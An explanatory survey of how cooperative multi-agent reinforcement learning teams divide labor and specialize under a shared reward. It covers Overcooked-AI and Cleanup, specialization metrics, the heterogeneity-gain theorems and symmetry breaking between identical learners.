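# How Teammates Divide Labor and Specialize Under a Shared Reward

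## Teams, shared rewards and what counts as a role

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs learn to act together using only a score that the team earns as a whole. No one tells them who should do what, but they often end up doing different things. In a simulated kitchen, for example, one cook may carry onions to the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves the soup. Human work groups and ant colonies also divide labor, and they raise similar questions about when splitting the work helps, how learners that start out alike come to differ, whether teammates that work well together have learned anything about one another, and what happens when a stranger replaces one of them.

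### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At every time step an agent, meaning here a program that acts, receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number back. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training shifts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*. What the agent maximizes is the reward it can expect over time,

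$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

When there are several agents, each can have its own reward $r_t$ (*individual reward*), so that one can do well while the others do badly, or all can receive the same reward (*shared reward*). Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shared reward as $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, because it depends on the state $s$ of the world and the actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all the agents. The agents still decide separately, each acting on its own history of observations, which cover only part of the world.

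One can also build a shared reward out of individual ones. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, give each member of a team the average of what all its members earned. In a team of six, an apple worth 1 point gives every member 1/6 of a point, including those nowhere near it. Averaging changes the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can give up $c$ points to give the other a larger benefit of $b$ points. Under individual reward, a player whose partner helps earns $b$ by withholding help and only $b-c$ by helping. If the two average their rewards, withholding earns $(b-c)/2$ and helping earns $b-c$, so helping earns more. Helping also earns more when the partner withholds help, because it yields $(b-c)/2$ instead of nothing.

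A shared reward does not show which agent earned it. Working out which agent's actions produced a team result is called *credit assignment*, and a learner that gets it wrong can pick up odd habits. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) give the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. They call the general problem, in which one agent does the work and the other learns to stay out of the way, the "lazy agent" problem.

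Most such teams learn by *self-play*, in which every player, including teammates, is a copy or past version of the learner or learns alongside it. Agents are usually evaluated with the same partners they trained with, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) includes both the shared training and the shared evaluation in its definition of self-play. A high self-play score therefore doesn't show how well any of the agents would do with other partners.

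Designers often use *parameter sharing*, in which every agent on the team has the same network weights. Each agent's experience then trains the same network, which speeds up learning, and two agents with the same observations have the same policy. Amato points out that agents can still act differently because they see different things. Designers also commonly add an index number to each agent's observation so that the network can tell the agents apart. Sunehag and colleagues call this number "role information", which is slightly misleading because the number contains no instructions. Training determines whether agent 2 acts differently from agent 1, and how.

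### Two test games

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked designed to make coordination hard. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles and counters. At each step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, and both cooks receive 20 points, whoever carried it.

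These rules don't assign either cook a job. Each could make whole soups alone, or one could handle the onions and the other the dishes. The game now has many variants, with tomatoes, extra pots and shorter recipes. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version with several recipes and still describes the game as a standard benchmark for cooperation between people and AI.

Cleanup is a game in which one necessary job, removing waste, earns no reward of its own. In the version from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents collect apples from a field, and each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it. A separate body of water feeds the field and slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that level, so the field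 stays bare until an agent cleans the water. Later versions are described in terms of a river and an orchard, and their details differ. Radke and colleagues use six agents, while *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test games, uses seven. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), growth stops once pollution reaches 40 percent.

Under individual reward, Cleanup is a social dilemma. Each agent earns more by staying among the apples as long as someone else cleans, but if they all stay, nobody earns anything. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest because the cleaner gets a share of every apple. The team still has to decide who cleans. Cleaning works only at close range, so an agent must leave the orchard to do it, and any agent could do it equally well.

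### Division of labor and role specialization

*Division of labor* means that teammates do different parts of a task within one episode. *Role specialization* is a stronger claim because it requires the same agent to keep the same part of the work over time or across episodes. Researchers can easily mistake a division of labor for role specialization.

OpenAI researchers trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders can barricade themselves with movable boxes, and two hiders will each fetch a different box. This is a division of labor, but each hider may simply have gone for the nearest box. If they had started in each other's places, they might have swapped boxes. In that case neither had a role, because both followed the same rule from different positions. To show that a hider has a role, one would have to vary its starting position over many episodes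 and find that it kept doing the same kind of work.

An agent with a role in this sense is a *specialist*, which does a narrow part of the task, whereas a *generalist* does all of it. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines both by their policies. A generalist takes every available action with some probability in at least some situations, while a specialist only takes actions from its own subset. Most real agents fall somewhere in between, so specialization needs to be measured by degree.

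### What can fix a role

An agent might keep to one job because a designer gave it a label or script, because the agents were built differently, or because agents that were interchangeable at the start learned to specialize.

Role labels are common in teams of language models. In *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such teams, the user defines a workflow and its roles. The framework can use the same model for every role while still keeping the roles separate, and it can compute a reward for each. The members of such a team differ because the workflow assigns them different tasks.

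Separate rewards assign roles much as a script does, even where nobody names a role. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, mention a search-and-rescue team in which one robot's only task is to remove debris while the others search. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, asked whether image-processing networks would divide up kinds of pictures. They gave all the networks a single objective because different rewards, they write, "would create roles by design".

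Some differences between agents are built in, such as differences in their bodies. A small drone can fly where a ground robot cannot, but its battery probably runs out sooner, so a sensible team will use the two differently. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) sort the possible differences between agents into five kinds: what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, what they are rewarded for, and their policies. The first four are part of the set-up chosen before training. A difference in policy can come from learning alone or from one of the other four differences.

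The five definitions compare the functions that govern each agent and leave out the situation in which an episode begins. Yet an agent's starting place can matter as much as its body. In Asymmetric Advantages, one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the layout gives one cook the better position for filling pots and the other the better position for delivering soup. In another, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish without the other, and the layout would force even two cooks with identical policies to do different work.

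The remaining source of roles is learning. Bettini and colleagues describe two identical drones with the same objective that monitor a site together. One surveys from far away and directs the other to the areas that need a closer look. Neither the hardware nor the reward determines which drone does which job. One sign that a role was learned is that different agents take it in different training runs. Radke and colleagues report that their Cleanup agents consistently divide the work, but that the same numbered agent does not always learn the same job in every trial. If a hidden difference between the agents had fixed the jobs, one would expect each agent to learn the same job every time.

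The three causes often mix in practice. OpenAI Five was a team of five networks that played the video game Dota 2. Each network controlled a hero with its own abilities, so a hero's role in the team might come as much from those abilities as from anything the network learned. In every later case, from OpenAI Five to ant colonies, we need to check whether a label or a body would have fixed the role anyway, because such a role is poor evidence of what a shared reward can bring about.

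### Measuring how far two agents differ

A common way to put a number on specialization is to count how often each agent takes each kind of action and ask how far the two sets of frequencies lie apart. Mieczkowski and colleagues do this in Overcooked-AI with seven actions: picking up onions, putting onions in a pot, the same two for tomatoes, picking up bowls, moving soup from pot to bowl, and serving. Walking and waiting do not count. If $P_1(a)$ is the share of action $a$ among everything the first agent did, and $P_2(a)$ the same for the second, then the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_2)$:

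$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,P_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P_1(a)\log_2\frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P_2(a)\log_2\frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}.$$

An action that an agent never takes contributes nothing to that agent's sum. With logarithms to base 2, the result for two agents lies between 0 and 1, and it is the same whichever agent comes first.

A task with just two subtasks, say onions and dishes, shows how the measure behaves. If both cooks split their time in the same way, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $M$ are all equal, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. If one cook handles only onions and the other only dishes, then $M$ is one half for each subtask. Each cook's sum is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, and so the divergence is 1. Now let one cook spend 75 percent of its actions on onions and 25 percent on dishes, and the other the reverse. $M$ is again one half for each, and both sums come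 to

$$0.75\log_2 1.5 + 0.25\log_2 0.5 \approx 0.439 - 0.25 = 0.189,$$

which makes the divergence about 0.19. That is lower than most people would guess for two cooks with such clear preferences. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a pair as specialists from 0.5 upward, and in this two-subtask kitchen a pair would need a split of roughly 89 to 11 to get there.

The number's meaning also depends on which actions are counted. Mieczkowski and colleagues take the frequencies from a run of the trained agents. When the run is a single episode, the number describes the division of labor in that episode. Two cooks that traded jobs after every episode would score 1 each time. Pooling each cook's actions over many episodes would give the same pair a score close to 0, because neither cook has a role.

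A high score also doesn't mean that the division of labor is useful. Suppose one cook makes three-onion soups alone, while the other keeps picking up bowls and setting them down on the counter. For each soup, the working cook picks up three onions, puts three onions in the pot, and picks up a bowl, fills it and serves it once. The other cook's only countable action is picking up bowls. The divergence between them is 0.74, well within the range for specialists, even though one cook does all the useful work. The frequencies describe how each agent distributes its own actions, but not how many it took or whether they helped. Mieczkowski and colleagues drop trials in which agents take none of the seven actions or earn no reward, but that rule would not exclude this pair.

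Davtyan and colleagues point to a similar gap in their own specialization score, which uses a different formula. The score can be close to 1 even when one network handles almost every image and each of the others handles only a tiny niche. They therefore also report utilization, which is 1 when the networks share the work equally and 0 when one does it all. A rough equivalent for two cooks would be to count what each contributed to the soups served, and then to see how many soups one cook can serve alone.

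## Theory: when a team gains from having specialists

Two cooks may serve more soup by taking separate jobs than by each doing everything, depending on the work and on how the team's score is calculated. Economists and biologists studied when specialization helps long before anyone trained teams of agents, and they found reasons to specialize that a theory based on reward alone leaves out.

### Skill, coordination and accelerating returns

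Adam Smith, in *Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave three reasons why the same number of people get more done when they divide the work. Each person becomes more skilful, nobody loses time switching between kinds of work, and people invent machines that shorten the work. In his pin-making example, from the chapter *Of the Division of Labor*, a man with no training in the trade could make hardly any pins, however hard he worked.

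These reasons hold only under certain conditions. People gain skill through practice only if they keep the same job, so this benefit is a reason for role specialization and not just for a division of labor. Avoiding a switch between tasks saves time only if switching is slow, as when a cook has to walk from the onions to the dishes. A trained network with fixed weights does not improve with practice, although it may have less to learn during training if it handles only the dishes.

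Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, modeled the argument from skill and added a limit to it. Their workers start out identical. The product requires a whole range of tasks, and each of the $n$ members of a team takes an equal share of them. In a team of four, each member covers a quarter of the tasks and has four times as long for each as someone who works alone. Members spend some of that time learning the task, which makes the rest more productive. In the main example, output per member therefore grows in proportion to $n^{\theta}$, where $\theta > 0$ measures how much learning raises productivity.

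Specialists also have to coordinate, and the cost per member, $C(n)$, grows with the team. People misinform one another, shirk when their own share of the output is small, and hold out for more when others depend on their part. If $B(n)$ is output per member before this cost, the best team size is the one that maximizes

$$y(n) = B(n) - C(n).$$

Suppose $B(n)=\sqrt{n}$ and $C(n)=0.25n$. The best team then has 4 members. If coordination is easier, with $C(n)=0.1n$, the best team has 25, and each member does a much narrower job. If $C$ did not grow with $n$, only the number of people available would limit the division of labor, which is close to Smith's view that the size of the market limits it. Becker and Murphy think coordination usually limits it more. For example, most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease, because parents often can't tell what is wrong and would have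 to take the child to several specialists. A fully shared reward removes quarrels over shares, but teammates can still misunderstand one another.

The number of potential partners affects specialization in simulations too. In *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026), eight agents faced a task with two peaks of demand. Isolated agents each had to cover both peaks and stayed generalists. Connected agents differed more from one another in larger groups, and connecting all eight cut the cost by nearly four orders of magnitude compared with isolation.

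Biologists have mostly looked for *accelerating returns*, where doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. *Losing out to improve group fitness* (Kramer and Kümmerli, 2021) connects this idea with Smith's point about skill. Returns can also accelerate because a task takes a lot of effort to start, or because two tasks interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which degrades the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so the two tasks are hard to combine in one cell.

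Rueffler and colleagues showed in 2012 that a group can gain from specialists even without accelerating returns, if its members already differ or if two kinds of specialist make each other more useful. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, applied this to cells that can either help the group or reproduce. Helpers are more useful when most of their help goes to the cells that reproduce. In a chain of cells with linear returns, the group gains from dividing labor once each cell passes more than half of the benefit it produces to its neighbors. In a well-mixed group of $n$ cells, the share has to exceed $(n-1)/n$. Both results assume that the cells can settle which of them does what. When cells took up roles at random, only accelerating returns favored a division of labor.

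### The heterogeneity gain

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) ask which shared rewards allow a team whose members can differ to outperform the best team of identical agents.

Take $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort to spend, and $r_{ij}$ is the amount that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. Effort can stand for many things, such as troops sent to a battlefield or nearness to a goal. With one row per agent and one column per task, these numbers form the effort matrix $A$. An *inner operator* $T_j$ turns column $j$ of the matrix, $a_j$, into a score for that task, and an *outer operator* $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

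$$R(A)=U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big).$$

Each operator could be the minimum, the mean, the maximum or one of many others. Both must be symmetric, so it doesn't matter which agent supplies the effort, and neither may decrease when one of its inputs increases.

In a homogeneous team, all the rows of $A$ are the same. Let $R_{\text{hom}}$ be the most that such a team can earn and $R_{\text{het}}$ the most that a team can earn when each agent chooses its own row. The *heterogeneity gain* is

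$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

It cannot be negative, because agents that are free to differ are also free to behave alike.

Two agents and two tasks are enough to show how much depends on the operators. Compare a pair of generalists with a pair of specialists:

$$A_{\text{gen}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{spec}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

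Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any single agent puts into it. For example, when two people look for two lost objects, a second person who searches less hard adds nothing. The team's reward is the mean of the two scores. The specialists score 1 on both tasks and earn 1, while the generalists score 0.5 on both and earn 0.5. Identical agents earn 0.5 however they split their effort, because putting $c$ into one task and $1-c$ into the other always gives a mean of 0.5. The gain from specializing is therefore 0.5. With $M$ tasks and at least $M$ agents, it is $(M-1)/M$.

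Now suppose a task's score is the mean effort, so only the total effort on the task matters. The two scores add up to 1 whatever the agents do, so every matrix gives a reward of 0.5 and the gain is 0.

This second result changes if effort is indivisible, so that each agent has to choose one task, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. Identical agents then choose the same task, so the other task scores 0 and the team earns 0. Specialists score 0.5 on each task and earn 0.5, a gain of 0.5. Both changes are necessary. If effort is divisible, generalists also score 0.5 on each task and earn the same reward as specialists. If effort is indivisible but the reward is the mean of the two scores, the score on the chosen task makes up for the 0 on the other.

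### Three theorems about curvature

Amir and colleagues trace the gain to how the two operators respond to unevenness. The efforts $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same total, but the first pair is less even. For longer lists with equal totals, one list is at least as uneven as another if its largest entry is at least as large, its two largest entries add up to at least as much, and so on. A symmetric function is *Schur-convex* if it never falls when its inputs become more uneven in this sense, and *Schur-concave* if it never rises. Either property is strict if the function's value changes whenever the unevenness does. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both. A sum such as $g(r_1)+\dots+g(r_N)$ is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex, as squaring is, and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave, as the square root is.

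The theorems apply to at least two agents and two tasks, with divisible effort. By Theorem 3.1, $\Delta R > 0$ if every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises strictly with every task score, unless every best plan for identical agents puts all the team's effort into one task. The proof starts with a best plan for identical agents that uses more than one task, then reassigns the work so that as few agents as possible supply the same total effort on each task. No task score falls and at least one rises, so the reward rises.

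Even with accelerating returns, specialists bring no gain if the team can earn as much by putting all its effort into one task. Suppose a task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts. Two specialists, each spending one unit of effort on a different task, score 1 on each. If the team's reward is the sum of the scores, they earn 2, but so do two identical agents that both spend everything on the same task. Taking the sum of the square roots of the scores instead penalizes neglecting a task. Specialists still earn 2, while identical agents earn $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ however they split their effort, so the gain from specializing is about 0.59.

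Theorem 3.2 covers the opposite kind of task. If every inner operator is Schur-concave, then $\Delta R = 0$. In any plan, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average for that task makes all the agents behave alike without lowering any score.

Theorem 3.3 also gives $\Delta R = 0$ if the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex, no task score is negative, a task with no effort scores 0, and the task scores always add up to the same total. Under these conditions, a team does best by putting all its effort into one task, which identical agents can also do. The condition on the total is strong. It holds when a task's score is the mean effort, but not when it is the largest effort, because specialists then raise the total from 1 to 2 in the two-task example.

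Roughly, a team gains from specialists when each task benefits from concentrated effort and the team does well only if no task is neglected. The theorems do not cover every such case. For instance, if the reward is the lowest score, raising one of the other scores does not change the reward, so Theorem 3.1 does not apply. Amir and colleagues worked out the gains for the lowest, mean and largest values directly.

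The analysis also covers two well-known games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels divide their troops among battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total on each battlefield counts, not which colonel sent the troops, so the gain is 0. In level-based foraging, agents collect food items, some of which need several agents at once. If one agent is enough for each item, identical agents all walk to the same item and collect one at a time, while a team that spreads out collects several. If each item needs two agents, a team of four can gain by splitting into pairs, but a team of two cannot.

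### Learning experiments

The heterogeneity gain compares the best possible teams, but training may not produce such teams. In their experiments, Amir and colleagues therefore trained one team with a separate network for each agent and another with a single shared network, and took the difference in reward.

Amir and colleagues' simplest test was a one-step game without observations, in which four agents divided their effort among four tasks. With indivisible effort, the learned gains equalled the predicted ones in all nine combinations of lowest, mean and largest. With divisible effort, the predicted gain was 0.75 for two of the combinations, and the learned gains were 0.69 and 0.72. They call this an exact match, which slightly overstates the result. With eight agents and eight tasks, the learned gain was −0.75 ± 0.5 for one combination where they had predicted no gain. That combination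 gave a reward only if all eight agents chose the same task, and agents with separate networks took longer to converge on one than agents sharing a single network. More training removed the difference.

Two further tests required the agents to move. In goal capture, two agents steer toward two goals, and effort depends on how near each agent is to each goal. In tag, two learning agents chase two scripted runners among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on a runner is 0 until it catches that runner and 1 afterward. Amir and colleagues treat effort as divisible in goal capture and indivisible in tag. The table compares the gains they predicted for two agents and two tasks with the gains they measured, given as averages and standard deviations over nine training runs. Because the measured rewards come from movement over time, the comparison covers only which gains are positive, not their exact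 size.

| Team reward | Task score | Predicted, divisible | Goal capture | Predicted, indivisible | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Lowest | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Lowest | Mean | 0 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Lowest | Largest | 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 1 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean | Lowest | 0 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 0 | −0.03 ± 0.04 |
| Mean | Mean | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
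| Mean | Largest | 0.5 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
| Largest | Lowest | 0 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Largest | Mean | 0 | −0.07 ± 0.08 | 0 | −0.11 ± 0.18 |
| Largest | Largest | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

The clear gains occur where the theory predicts them. The reward with the lowest team score and the mean task score is a good check, because it should produce a gain only when effort is indivisible, and it produced one in tag but not in goal capture. Amir and colleagues also count the tag result for the mean of the largest efforts as a gain, but it is much weaker evidence because the spread between runs is four times the average.

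In goal capture, two rewards had the same predicted gain of 0.5, but the actual gain was 0.21 when the lowest score counted and 0.12 when the mean counted. Amir and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each reward is for identical agents to learn. With the lowest-score reward, the only best plan for identical agents is for both to steer to the midpoint between the goals, and they seldom find it, whereas the mean reward gives them many equally good plans. Some of the larger gain is therefore due to the shared network's trouble in learning rather than a greater advantage of specialists.

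With eight chasers and three runners, the two rewards that should favor specialists produced gains of 1.24 ± 0.62 and 0.11 ± 0.08. Three control rewards produced negative values, from about −0.2 to −3.7.

The reward in the football drill fits the theory only in part. Two agents had to move the ball toward the goal and hold off a scripted opponent. On top of the usual football reward, they received one built from the two operators, with the ball and the opponent as the two tasks. The gain was 1.76 ± 0.72 when the added reward used the lowest of the largest efforts and 1.18 ± 0.11 when it used their mean. For two controls it was 0.01 ± 0.07 and −0.08 ± 0.73. Because the controls show almost no gain, the gain in the other two cases probably did not come from the football itself. Agents with a shared network tended to both go for the ball or both go for the opponent.

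Amir and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. Their search method, HetGPS (Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search), trains both teams while it adjusts the reward in whatever direction widens the gap between them. It finds that direction by calculating how a small change in the reward's settings would affect the result of the whole simulated episode. For this they needed operators that change smoothly, such as

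$$T_t(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{e^{t x_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{t x_k}}\,x_i .$$

At $t=0$ this is the mean. It approaches the largest value as $t$ increases and the lowest value as $t$ decreases. In goal capture, the search began with the mean for both operators. Over 13 runs it pushed the inner operator toward the largest value and the outer operator toward the lowest, as we would expect from the theorems. It did the same in three runs that began at the wrong ends, with $t=-5$ for the inner operator and $t=5$ for the outer one. After 100 million simulated steps, $t$ averaged about 23 for the inner operator and −17 for the outer one, though the operator hardly changes beyond about ±5. The search is good evidence that the curvature argument still works when agents have to move and learn. But it covered only rewards of the form that the theory assumes, so it could not have found a different reason to specialize.

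### When identical networks act differently

The theorems are about behavior, but the experiments compare networks. Amir and colleagues showed the difference by adding a range sensor to goal capture, so that agents could detect one another. Under the reward with the largest gain, the measured gain shrank and eventually disappeared as they raised the sensor's range from 0 to 0.35.

Specialists were still worth just as much, but the team with the shared network had also learned to split up. A rule such as "if the other agent is closer to the left goal, go right" is enough to send two agents with the same network to different goals. Bettini and colleagues call this *behavioral typing*. They give the example of two robots carrying a package, where a shared network can make the robot at the back behave differently from the one at the front because each can observe which end it is at. A small measured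 gain can therefore mean either that dividing labor is useless or that agents with a shared network have learned to do it too. Only the agents' behavior can show which explanation is right.

An index number can serve the same purpose as a sensor. *MD-BED* (Hedman, 2026) trained three programs to choose where to take measurements to locate two hidden sources. The programs shared a total of twelve measurements and had no access to each other's results. When all three were trained to maximize the information in their pooled data, a shared network with index numbers collected almost as much information as three separate networks (8.43 versus 8.45 on the study's measure). The shared network did worse without index numbers. When each program was trained to maximize only the value of its own data, adding index numbers made no difference. Hedman concludes that index numbers make it possible for agents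 to behave differently, but the objective has to give them an incentive to do so.

### What the theory leaves open

A heterogeneity gain gives a team a reason to divide labor, but not to keep the same roles over time. Because the operators are symmetric, two specialists could swap tasks after every episode without changing the reward. For the same reason, a team that gains from specializing has at least two equally good ways to assign the work, and the reward alone does not explain how identical learners settle on one.

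The theory also considers only the reward, though Amir and colleagues point out that how the environment responds to actions can be enough to make specialists useful. Overcooked-AI is probably an example. Under Theorem 3.2, specialists bring no gain if effort means time spent on each job and only the total counts. But a cook who alternates between onions and dishes loses time walking back and forth, as in Smith's point about switching time, and two cooks can block each other in a narrow kitchen. Mieczkowski and colleagues account for some of these constraints by basing their prediction on how far agents can do a task in parallel. Other problems, such as several robots handling one object, may not fit the effort matrix.

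Finally, the theorems compare the best plans but do not guarantee that any learning method will reach them, so a team can miss a gain that is available to it. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), researchers at OpenAI have encountered this problem while running thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems: agents trained together easily get stuck working independently and never divide the labor effectively.

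## How identical learners come to play different roles

When agents start out alike, nothing favors one assignment of jobs over another, but training often leads them to one anyway. *Symmetry breaking* is the process by which interchangeable agents come to behave differently.

### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose that two agents each choose task A or task B without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. Agent 1 chooses A with probability $p$, and agent 2 chooses A with probability $q$. The expected reward is

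$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning methods, change each policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. Here the direction depends on two slopes:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1-2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1-2p.$$

Each agent's slope depends only on what the other agent does. If agent 2 chooses A less than half the time, agent 1's slope is positive, and agent 1 learns to choose A more often.

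At $p=q=0.5$ both slopes are 0, and the team earns 0.5 on average. Agents that followed the slopes exactly would stay there, but any small difference between their probabilities grows. Say $p$ starts at 0.55 and $q$ at 0.45, and each update changes a probability by half its slope. The slopes are 0.1 and −0.1, so the first update moves the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. Later updates move them to 0.70 and 0.30, then 0.90 and 0.10, and finally 1 and 0, where the agents always choose different tasks. The gap between the probabilities doubles with every update until they reach their limits.

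A shared preference disappears instead. Agents that start at 0.60 and 0.56 both lean toward A. Both slopes are negative, but agent 2's is steeper because agent 1 leans further toward A. One update moves them to 0.54 and 0.46, and from there they separate as before. Agent 2 ends up with B even though it initially preferred A.

The initial difference can come from each network's random starting weights. Even if $p$ and $q$ were both exactly 0.5, training would soon separate them, because real learners estimate the slopes from the actions they happen to try. If agent 1 tries A, agent 2 tries B and the team earns 1, both become more likely to repeat what they did. Either way, chance decides which agent gets which task. The trained weights carry this assignment from one episode to the next, which makes it a role and not just a division of labor. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on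 the opposite assignment, so an agent from one pair and an agent from the other could both choose the same task if they were teamed together.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. They prove that policy-gradient learners with separate policies can reach an optimal assignment and note that the starting values may determine which one.

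### What a shared network needs

Parameter sharing removes the difference between agents that symmetry breaking needs. When both agents use one policy, $p = q$ and the expected reward becomes $2p(1-p)$, which, as Fu and colleagues point out, is never more than 0.5. If the shared network is deterministic, agents with identical inputs take identical actions, so they always choose the same task and earn 0.

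Agents with the same network need something else to distinguish them if they are to take on different roles. This can be a label, a different viewpoint, private memory or randomness. A label such as an index number is enough in principle, since the network can learn "agent 1 takes A, agent 2 takes B". Each agent keeps its label from one episode to the next, so it also keeps its role.

Agents that share one network can take on different roles if what each agent observes distinguishes it from its teammates. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit against a squad run by a script. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each SMAC map has fixed units and starting positions, while the later SMACv2 randomizes both in every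 episode. In SMAC, a shared network could learn that the unit starting at the top always goes around the side. In SMACv2, it would have to work out the roles again in each episode.

Identical agents can divide labor by choosing at random and remembering what worked. Suppose two agents each choose a task at random, repeat the choice if the team scored, and otherwise choose at random again. Over ten rounds of the two-task game, they would earn 0.90 per round on average, compared with 0.5 for random choice alone. But if their memories are wiped between episodes, they have to settle the division by chance again each time, so their roles don't last beyond an episode.

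### Labels, separate networks and partial sharing

Separate networks make it easy for agents to differ, but they need more training data. If thirty agents act for 1,000 steps, one shared network learns from 30,000 agent-steps of experience. Thirty separate networks get 1,000 each, and each must separately learn what all the agents need to know. If the agents are split into five groups of six, with one network per group, each network gets 6,000.

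In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the options in a larger version of the two-task game. In their Specialisation Game, $n$ agents choose among $n$ actions for ten rounds, and each agent sees everyone's choices from the previous round. If $k$ agents choose the same action, each earns $1/k$, so the average reward equals the fraction of actions that at least one agent chose. The table gives the average reward after 10,000 training steps, and its last column gives the expected reward when every agent chooses at random, $1-(1-1/n)^n$.

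| Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no labels | Shared, with labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Without labels, all the agents chose the same action. Labels helped little. Sixteen labeled agents covered only about two of the sixteen actions, far fewer than they would have by choosing at random. Agents with separate networks did best at every team size, but with sixteen agents they did only as well as random choice. Their lead in the largest team therefore doesn't show that they had learned who should do what.

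The ranking reversed in a companion game that rewards agents for all choosing the same action. The shared network without labels scored a perfect 1.00 at every team size, while the score for separate networks fell from 0.83 with two agents to 0.07 with sixteen.

Tessera and colleagues attribute the trouble with labels to *gradient conflict*. The label and the observation pass through the same weights, and the two agents' inputs differ only in the label, so an update that makes agent 1 more likely to choose A also changes what agent 2 does. The researchers compared the agents' updates and found that they tended to point in opposing directions. When the network received only the label, the conflict almost disappeared and the scores improved. In a one-round version of the game, where there is nothing to observe, labeled agents stayed close to the best possible score.

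So labels can be enough in some tasks, as they were for Hedman's measuring programs. Labeled agents also kept up in a navigation task with two or four agents, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to the task's frequent rewards. But studies of labels need to change one thing at a time. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (2026) includes a condition that removes the role labels and also replaces the roles' separate policies with one shared policy. Either change could cause a drop in performance, so the paper treats any drop as an upper bound on the effect of the labels.

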